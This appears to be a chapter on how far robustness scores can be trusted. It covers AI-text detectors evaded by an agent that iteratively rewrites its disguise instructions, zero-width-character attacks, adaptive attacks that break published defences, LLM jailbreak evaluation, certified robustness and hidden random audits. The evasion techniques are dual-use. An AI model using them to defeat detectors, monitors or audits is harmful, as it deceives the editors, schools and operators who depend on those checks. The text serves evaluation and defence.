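A deliberate attack can do much more damage. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, used an AI agent to write instructions for disguising AI-generated scientific abstracts. The agent saw only the detector's verdicts. It tried an instruction, checked which rewritten texts passed as human, and revised the instruction until most did. Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27.0% of the disguised ones.

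Pangram's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human and AI texts, fell from 98% to 63.5%. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that it classified all the human abstracts correctly in both tests, so its false-positive rate stayed at about zero while it lost most of its ability to find AI text.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, 100 of them written by AI. At these rates, the detector flags about 96 before the attack and 27 after it, with no false accusations in either case. Overall accuracy falls from 99.6% to 92.7%. An editor who doesn't know which abstracts AI wrote sees only the share of flagged abstracts fall from 9.6% to 2.7%, and could easily conclude that fewer authors are using AI.

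Ren and colleagues propose retraining the detector on the unlabelled texts it receives. Texts disguised with the same instruction tend to resemble each other, so a batch can reveal a pattern that is invisible in a single text. Their method looks for a classifier that accepts every text known to be human-written and as few of the unlabelled texts as possible. It detected 93.3% of the disguised text. The comparison with Pangram is only approximate, because Pangram classified whole abstracts and the new method classified single sentences.

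After three rounds in which the attacker adapted to the latest detector, the new method detected 99% of disguised sentences, while a conventional detector retrained with labels after each round detected 49.2%. The reported balanced accuracies imply that both wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. An operator who compared only false positives would find almost no difference, and both rates are far too high for accusing individual writers.

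The method also needs a batch containing enough disguised texts. The people submitting those texts supply part of the training data, so somebody could try to mislead the retraining, as with the streaming systems that retrain themselves after a drift alarm. Ren and colleagues warn that no method will work if AI writing becomes indistinguishable from human writing.

Detection rates can also fall without an attacker. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34.0% of the model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI, although Pangram had reported 99.5% in its own test. The rate rose considerably after an update in May. Human writing also changes. One method for estimating the share of AI text, trained on abstracts from 2010, attributed 2.3% of sentences from that year to AI and 15.1% from 2020, when AI can have written almost none of them.

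### Evidence that detectors are stable

Other studies have found detectors to be very reliable. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that Pangram produces essentially no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages. *DAMAGE*, by Masrour, Emi and Spero, examined 19 tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Many detectors failed on the rewritten text, but one trained on a wide range of altered examples caught it with few false positives. Ren and colleagues found that this kind of training forces an attacker to make more attempts, though their attacking agent still succeeded eventually.

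The best evidence for stability concerns false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked essays submitted before ChatGPT existed and found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled them "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted as alarms. Epoch AI found that counting "mixed" verdicts as detections would have reduced Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%. An operator who changes how "mixed" verdicts are counted is in effect moving the alarm threshold.

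In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. Its miss rate was not significantly higher for newer language models, and it caught text from some recent models particularly well. But it missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field, with the most misses in the health sciences. Nobody had tried to disguise these texts from the detector. False positives on unaltered human text are rare in most of these tests, but miss rates vary widely.

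Using two detectors may reveal some failures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran texts through a commercial disguising tool and compared the scores from Pangram and GPTZero. For texts from 2023 to 2025, the correlation between the two detectors' rankings fell from 0.74 to 0.19, and Pangram's average score fell almost to zero. Such a large drop in agreement suggests that at least one detector has stopped working, but a school with a single detector would see only reassuringly low scores.

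### Invisible characters and false accusations

Even the low false-positive rate depends on nobody altering the human texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine openly available detectors at thresholds that flagged about 1% of unaltered human documents. They then inserted zero-width characters, which readers cannot see. This is closer to a crafted perturbation than style imitation is, although they did not optimise the changes for a particular detector.

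One of the detectors measures how probable a language model finds each word. Its results show how the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion:

| Texts altered | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.752 |
| AI texts only | 0.996 |
| AI and human texts | 0.576 |

The invisible characters make every text look more like AI to this detector, and they affect human texts even more than AI texts. At the original threshold, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents. If testers alter only the AI texts, as most earlier studies did, they miss this effect, and the attack seems to make the detector nearly perfect. Across all nine detectors and two collections of text, Shill and Nandi found 39 cases in which an attack raised the AUROC when they altered only the AI texts. None remained a significant improvement when they altered both the human and AI texts.

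A detector that did better on unaltered text could do much worse on altered human documents. Fast-DetectGPT, which also uses word probabilities, can run on different language models. With a weaker model, it had an AUROC of 0.828 on unaltered text and flagged 2% of the altered human documents. With the stronger model that its developers recommend, it had an AUROC of 0.854 but flagged 99.9% of the altered documents.

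Paraphrasing, by contrast, raised the AUROC of Binoculars, one of the better detectors, from 0.854 to 0.935, but reduced the share of AI texts the detector caught at the fixed threshold from 74% to 68%. Binoculars ranked the paraphrased texts above human texts more consistently, but fewer of them scored above the threshold.

Invisible characters are easy to remove. After Shill and Nandi stripped them out and standardised the remaining text, the word-probability detector's false-accusation rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%, and all nine detectors returned to their normal performance. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms was harder to counter, because software has no record of the original words and can't restore them. This cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% while mostly preserving the meaning.

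## How far can a robustness score be trusted?

The figures for engines, insulin monitors and text detectors under attack, like most robustness scores, depend on which attacks the researchers ran. When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and the input counts as robust either way. The score is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence.

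Several attacks together give a tighter limit than one. If xₐ is the altered input that attack a produces, then

robust accuracy ≤ E[ min over a of 1{f(xₐ) = y} ] ≤ min over a of E[ 1{f(xₐ) = y} ]

When a system is tested against several attacks, its robustness can be scored in two ways. The first score is its accuracy under the single most damaging attack. The second is the share of inputs it gets right under every attack. If two attacks each leave half the inputs correct, but not the same half, the first score is 50% and the second is zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the second score.

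The limit also applies to only one threat model. Athalye and colleagues note that training a model against attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives little protection against attacks that cap some other measure of the change's size.

### How weak attacks inflated the scores

Most attacks follow the model's gradient, so a defence can score well by making the gradient useless while the model stays as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on this. They got past six of the seven completely and the other partially.

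One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues instead computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 80% to 30%, which was lower than the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone, even though the defence included adversarial training. Other defences hid the gradient with random changes to the input, or with long chains of computation that made it vanishingly small or extremely large.

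Rounding can also hide a gradient. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a score of 2 and the other class a score of 0, which makes p about 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no decision, but p is now within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1. The computer rounds p to 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean inputs and 79.7% under a gradient attack that used the usual loss, but a wider set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

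Other scores were too high because the attack stopped too early. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied 13 newer defences and found that one had been tested mostly with attacks that stopped after ten steps. Restarting an attack from a different random point often lowers accuracy by another ten points or more. Testers also can't justify a short attack by saying that a longer one takes too much computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

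By 2020, nearly all papers on defences included an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless got past all 13. Many of the papers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The tools for a better attack were already well known, so Tramèr and colleagues blame the method of testing and not a lack of technique. These are some of the results from the two studies:

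| Defence | Figure | Reported | Under a stronger attack | Flaw in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 80% | 30% | Gradient hidden by steps |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images first | Robust accuracy | 46% | 9% | No attack on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | Robust accuracy | 32.8% | 0% | Attack fitted to a few fixed patterns |
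| k-winners with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradient hidden, few steps |
| Error-correcting codes | Robust accuracy | 57% | Under 5% | Gradient lost to rounding |
| Noise-based detector | Detection rate | 71.4% | 0% | Attack not adapted to the detector |

The detector in the last row adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and the detector flags both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. In the final version of the attack, altered images set off fewer alarms than untouched ones.

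Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to zero.

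The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when attackers could change each colour value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey, and with ten classes no model can then do better than about 10%. The paper cited the accuracy curve containing this result as evidence that its defence was not hiding the gradient.

Researchers later began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still hide its gradient. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning.

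### What AutoAttack standardised

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four fixed attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that stays the same when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that flips the answer, and the fourth tries random changes without using a gradient. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for six defences, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

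| Defence | Reported | Gradient, usual loss | Gradient, new loss | Smallest change | Random search | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Uesato and colleagues' unlabelled images | 56.3% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 56.8% | 66.4% | 56.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
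| k-winners | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| A 2020 defence with 93.5% clean accuracy | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Adversarial interpolation's reported score was more than 20 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, so a buyer relying on reported scores would have chosen it. Under AutoAttack, it scored more than seven points lower than plain adversarial training. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues' score under AutoAttack was within 0.3 points of the reported one.

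Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to test 49 models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the model's original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Each of the four attacks also did badly on at least one model. On one, the gradient attack with the usual loss left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did, and even the most reliable attack had a gap of nearly 12 points on one model. On one model of handwritten digits, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high.

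AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its score is still only an upper limit on a system's robustness, and Croce and Hein call it a "minimal test". The k-winners defence, for example, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever a tiny change in the input alters which values survive. AutoAttack reduced this defence's accuracy to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence, though the two networks were not identical. Their attack smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around each image. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack also tries only to change a classifier's label, so a system with a detector needs a further test.

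*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack figure. The listing can therefore reflect a better attack found by an outside tester. A company that buys a model with its own private defence does not have these outside testers.

Researchers don't always run AutoAttack in full, or at all. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. That difference is small, though with 2,500 images a score near 70% can differ from the full-set figure by about 0.8 points through chance alone. Replacing AutoAttack with a single attack inflates scores more. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*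 (2025), the same method scores 51.3% under a common 50-step gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, used simpler, weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. But two of the training setups it studied improved robustness under the simpler attacks and not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. A weak attack can rank fragile models by how much effort it takes to fool them, but it shouldn't be used to claim that any of them is safe.

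### Could the test have found a failure?

A low score is convincing because the attack has produced the failures. A high score needs separate evidence that the attack was capable of producing them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get this evidence by planting a known weakness in the model and checking whether the attack finds it:

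1. Take a test image and generate many random altered versions well inside the budget, plus at least one at its outer edge.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its final layer. Train the new layer to give one answer for the unaltered image and the inner versions, and another for the edge version. Make sure that it separates them perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on this new model. The edge version is a failure within the budget, so a good enough attack should find it or another one.
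4. Repeat this for other images. The test score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The test also includes a random search with about as many tries as the attack gets. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find. A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In one, the attack must find an altered image that the detector passes. In the other, it must find an altered image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one version.

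Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. One of the remaining two had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 on the test, so it missed the planted weakness on 96% of images. The failure led them to a bug in the evaluation code. Some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack, so the tester was not attacking the model as people would use it. After they fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1%.

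The other was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The attack originally used to evaluate it targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-weakness test. In the first, the attack pushed each image away from the model's own answer instead of the true label. When the model had misclassified an image, this sometimes corrected the mistake, accidentally producing what Tao and colleagues call a hypocritical example. The test can't detect this bug because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the second, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search found it more than 75% of the time.

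The test can't prove that a defence is weak or that its score is right. Four of the improved attacks also failed it, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that still stronger attacks exist. Defences with unusual final layers need their own version of the test. A buyer can still reasonably ask a supplier for the result, because the supplier can run the test with the attack it has already used, without knowing how to break the defence.

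### Does the score predict what real attackers achieve?

A score can be accurate for its threat model and still be a poor guide to real attacks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers's 2025 doctoral thesis at Umeå University, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance. This conclusion comes from a 2023 survey of attacks and defences in computer vision that Meyers wrote with two colleagues, so it predates current models and doesn't cover language models. It is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that real attackers rarely limit themselves to small pixel changes, a problem that testing with a better attack under the same limit would not fix.

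The thesis also reports that attackers can often craft inputs in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the task, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders. Meyers proposes a different metric based on training rate and on survival time, which is how long a system works correctly before it fails. He intends it mainly for rejecting vulnerable designs early.

Robustness is even harder to measure in language models, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025; 2026 version titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*). Success is easy to define for an attack on an image classifier: a small change to the image produces a wrong label. The corresponding attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, which succeeds if the output is "harmful", a term with no formal definition. There is also no natural perturbation budget, because any text might work.

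Without a limit on changes to the input or an exact goal for the attack, testers can't search for the worst case as they do with images. Text is made of separate words and characters, so gradients are a poor guide to finding attacks, and people still find better ones than software does. Safeguards on language models have scored far worse under adaptive tests than under static ones. Rando and colleagues say that the original evaluations of some of these defences overestimated their robustness.

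Marking the results introduces more error. Testers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, but these judges make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that theirs accepted a colon as a correct answer. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. If the defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. A safeguard that refuses everything would also score perfectly, so testers must measure how useful the system remains. Companies also often update their models without notice, which makes a published score impossible to reproduce.

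Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own argument. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. They partly accept this, but still want researchers to study some narrow, well-defined problems where progress is measurable. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never give out certain information in any context, whereas an image classifier must still tell cats from dogs. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

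A third reply is that several layers of protection, some of them secret, may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing them properly. The last reply is that newer models are measurably harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may be true of average attacks but doubt that it holds for the worst case. Fewer successful attacks are a real improvement for an operator whose service can tolerate an occasional bad answer, but much less of one where a single success would be a disaster.

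Image classifiers have this problem too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It finds that adversarial training has remained effective, despite its known drawbacks.

### Reporting a score

"44% robust" is not a usable claim unless it comes with the attack, the budget and the amount of computation. For the 2018 adversarially trained model, a fuller statement is that accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is at most 44.0% against an attacker who knows the whole model and changes each colour value by up to 8/255. AutoAttack produced this limit with 100 steps in each run of its three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 random tries per image. Used separately, the attacks left accuracy between 44.3% and 53.1%.

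The lowest score in such a range is the one to plan with, and averaging the scores would hide it. The spread between the highest and lowest scores is about 9 points for adversarial training, 59 for k-winners and 89 for the last defence in the AutoAttack table. A wide spread shows that the score depends heavily on the choice of attack, so a supplier who ran only one attack could have reported a score almost anywhere in that range. A narrow spread is reassuring only if the attacks differ in kind. Tramèr and colleagues criticise a paper that ran several attacks so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

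Repeating the test with more steps and larger budgets can also expose a faulty attack. If accuracy is still falling when the steps run out, the attack stopped too early, and if it levels off above chance at an enormous budget, the attack is broken. For a language model, the report should give the model version, the test date, the judge and the number of attempts per request, because changing any of them can change the score.

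## Which indicators keep their meaning under attack?

An operator can't rely on attack-based scores, because a stronger attack can lower them. A few other indicators come with a guarantee that holds against every attacker who meets certain conditions. These indicators differ in what they guarantee, the assumptions they depend on and how much computation they need.

### Certified radius

For a linear classifier, a short calculation can replace the attack. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

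|w·x| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

and no change of smaller overall length can alter the output. In the earlier example, the average distance is 0.25 for the classifier with one strong input and 0.55 for the one with 3,072 weak inputs. By this measure the second is more robust, yet changes of 0.03 per input reverse nearly all its decisions. That is possible because changing all 3,072 inputs by 0.03 adds up to an overall length of 1.66. If size means the largest change to any one input, the safe distances are 0.25 and 0.01, and the ranking reverses. A certificate therefore covers only the measure of size it was proved for.

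Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a similar guarantee for any classifier, including a neural network. Randomised smoothing wraps the classifier in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and count how often it outputs each class.
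3. Output the most common class.

Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The output then stays the same for every change of overall length less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

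The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, the share of copies in the top class falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, that gives these limits:

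| Length of the change | Lowest possible share for the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so knowing its weights doesn't help an attacker. But nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit. Suppose every copy gets the same class, σ is 0.5 and the operator accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk that the certificate is wrong. A hundred copies then support a radius of 0.75, a thousand support 1.23 and 100,000 support 1.91. Each copy requires another run of the model, so certifying a larger radius takes more computation.

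An operator can use the radius on live inputs without any labels. If a received input has a radius of 1.16, every input closer than that gets the same output. The operator therefore knows that an attacker who moved the original by less than 1.16 did not change the output, but not whether the output is right.

The radius is also hard to fake. A later result that Cohen and colleagues cite implies that changing an input by a distance r can raise or lower its radius by at most r, apart from sampling error. But an attacker who can make larger changes can still push an input deep into the wrong class, where its radius will also be large.

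### What certification costs

The noise makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper limit. The certified radii are small. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all the colour values of a 224-by-224 image, is only a third of a step per value. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4 steps per value allows changes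 of length up to about 6.1, so none of these certificates covers it.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and it can be far below a classifier's performance under an actual attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) crafted inputs against a substitute model and tried them on a smoothed classifier. Between 91.4% and 100% of the correct classifications stayed correct, while certified accuracy was between 59.4% and 81.7%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since certified accuracy also counts inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The attack was static, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. The paper attributes part of the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per input.

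Smoothing can be applied to any classifier, but it gives useful radii only if the classifier copes with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares three earlier methods on CIFAR-10, measuring an attack's size by the sum of its changes to the image. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 10% to 13% for networks with ordinary training, about the same as guessing, and 56% to 70% for networks trained on noisy images. The paper's own method replaces much of the sampling with a formula and makes certification almost ten times faster.

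Choosing the noise level σ is also difficult. Low noise gives high certified accuracy at small radii but can't certify large ones, while heavy noise can certify large radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise separately for each input. One smoothed model selects the noise level, and a second uses it to classify the input. The guarantee holds only where neither the noise level nor the classification can change, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their risks of error add up. Compared with earlier methods that vary the noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and by 20.0% at 0.75. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The accuracy gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 50% to 60%.

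Lipschitz networks can be certified without sampling. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d moves its list of class scores by at most L × d. If distance is Euclidean and the top class leads the runner-up by m, no change shorter than m / (√2 × L), the certified radius, can alter the output. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.71, the radius is 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of such networks, points out that once L is known, a certificate takes a single run of the model. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite L, except those with attention layers, which most language models use. But the L that can be proved for an ordinary network is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful, so developers design Lipschitz networks to keep L at 1.

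That restriction used to limit the size of these networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier Lipschitz networks. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results when the size of a change to the input is measured by its overall length. None of these guarantees cover an attacker who crops or repaints an image.

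### Certified detection

Certificates can also cover an anomaly detector. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses a classifier's confidence as the sign that an input is normal, and proves an upper limit on how far an attacker can raise that confidence on an abnormal image.

The proof uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each value in the network with a range. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and the attacker can move each by up to 0.01. Without an attack, the output is 0.40. Under attack, it can range from 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35 to 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each class score, and these ranges set an upper limit on the network's confidence. For one picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, the limit was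 22.7%. If the alarm flags every picture with confidence below 50%, no change of up to 0.01 per colour value can stop it from flagging this one.

In an ordinary network the ranges become too wide to be useful, so Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, trains the network to keep them narrow on a large set of unrelated images. To get a guaranteed AUROC, they assign each abnormal image the proven upper limit on its confidence. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this figure and the AUROC measured under attack. The budget allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

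| Normal and abnormal images | Detector | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | GOOD | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ACET (adversarial training on outliers) | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
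| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect on house numbers and does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it is barely above chance at best, because the two sets of images look alike and some of the training outliers even belonged to CIFAR-10's own classes. Relaxing the training for the hardest 20% of outliers improves detection of unaltered images but lowers the guarantee to 0.423. ACET did much better under attack than either version of GOOD, but its performance is not proven. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that such figures may be too high even after 500 attack steps and several restarts, since a network's output can be completely flat around an abnormal image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

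The guarantee covers only altered abnormal images, not normal images altered to cause false alarms. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses smoothing to get a similar limit on confidence without special training. This limit applies to changes measured by their Euclidean length.

A certified figure can also be the wrong one to watch. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes WARDEN, a detector that updates itself in use and has a certified limit on its false-positive rate. In a stress test, the attacker moved every abnormal input partway towards the nearest normal example.

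| Share of the distance moved | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificate held throughout, and the false-positive rate improved while detection collapsed. But the attacker moved the network's internal features directly, which may be impossible with real inputs. An input moved 75% of the way may also hardly count as abnormal.

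### Hidden random audits

An audit requires no theory about the model. The operator picks inputs at random, has people label them and looks for failures that somebody caused. Suppose an attacker alters 1% of inputs, the model fails on 95% of those, and reviewers can recognise such failures. Each audited input then has a 0.95% chance of revealing the attack. The chance of finding at least one in n inputs is

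1 − (1 − 0.0095)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 314. With 5% of inputs under attack, 62 are enough, and with 0.1% the operator needs 3,152. The size of the perturbation doesn't matter, and neither does the attacker's knowledge of the model.

If an audit of 314 inputs finds no crafted failures, the operator can be 95% confident that successful attacks make up less than about 0.95% of inputs. In a service with a million inputs a day, that could still mean up to about 9,500 successful attacks daily. Where a few inputs matter most, the operator can sample those more heavily. In the earlier fraud example, the attacker altered the 100 largest of 10,000 payments. Auditing 314 of the 1,000 largest payments would find about 30 crafted failures, compared with about three in a same-sized sample of all payments.

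The calculation assumes that audited inputs are as likely to be attacked as any others. An attacker who knows which inputs the operator will audit can avoid them, and the operator will then find no crafted failures, however large the audit. If the attacker can recognise and avoid only half the audited inputs, the operator needs to audit about 630 inputs instead of 314. In the week of intermittent attacks described earlier, 314 audits spread at random over the seven days would find about 11 or 12 crafted failures, while 314 audits on Monday would find none.

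The safest procedure is to store every input as it arrives and draw the sample afterwards, using random numbers that outsiders can't predict. Audited inputs should go through the system like the rest, because an extra delay or log entry could reveal which ones were chosen. The attacker must also have no access to the stored copies or the reviewers' labels.

Audits become much weaker if reviewers can't tell crafted failures from ordinary ones. Reviewers can then measure only the total error rate, which rises from 5% to 5.9% in this example. Detecting that rise with 95% probability, at a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm, takes about 6,900 labelled inputs if the operator already knows the normal error rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate the normal rate from a second sample of equal size, each sample needs about 13,800 inputs. In both cases, reviewers learn only that errors have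 increased, not why. A record from a second source, such as another camera, can help them recognise tampering.

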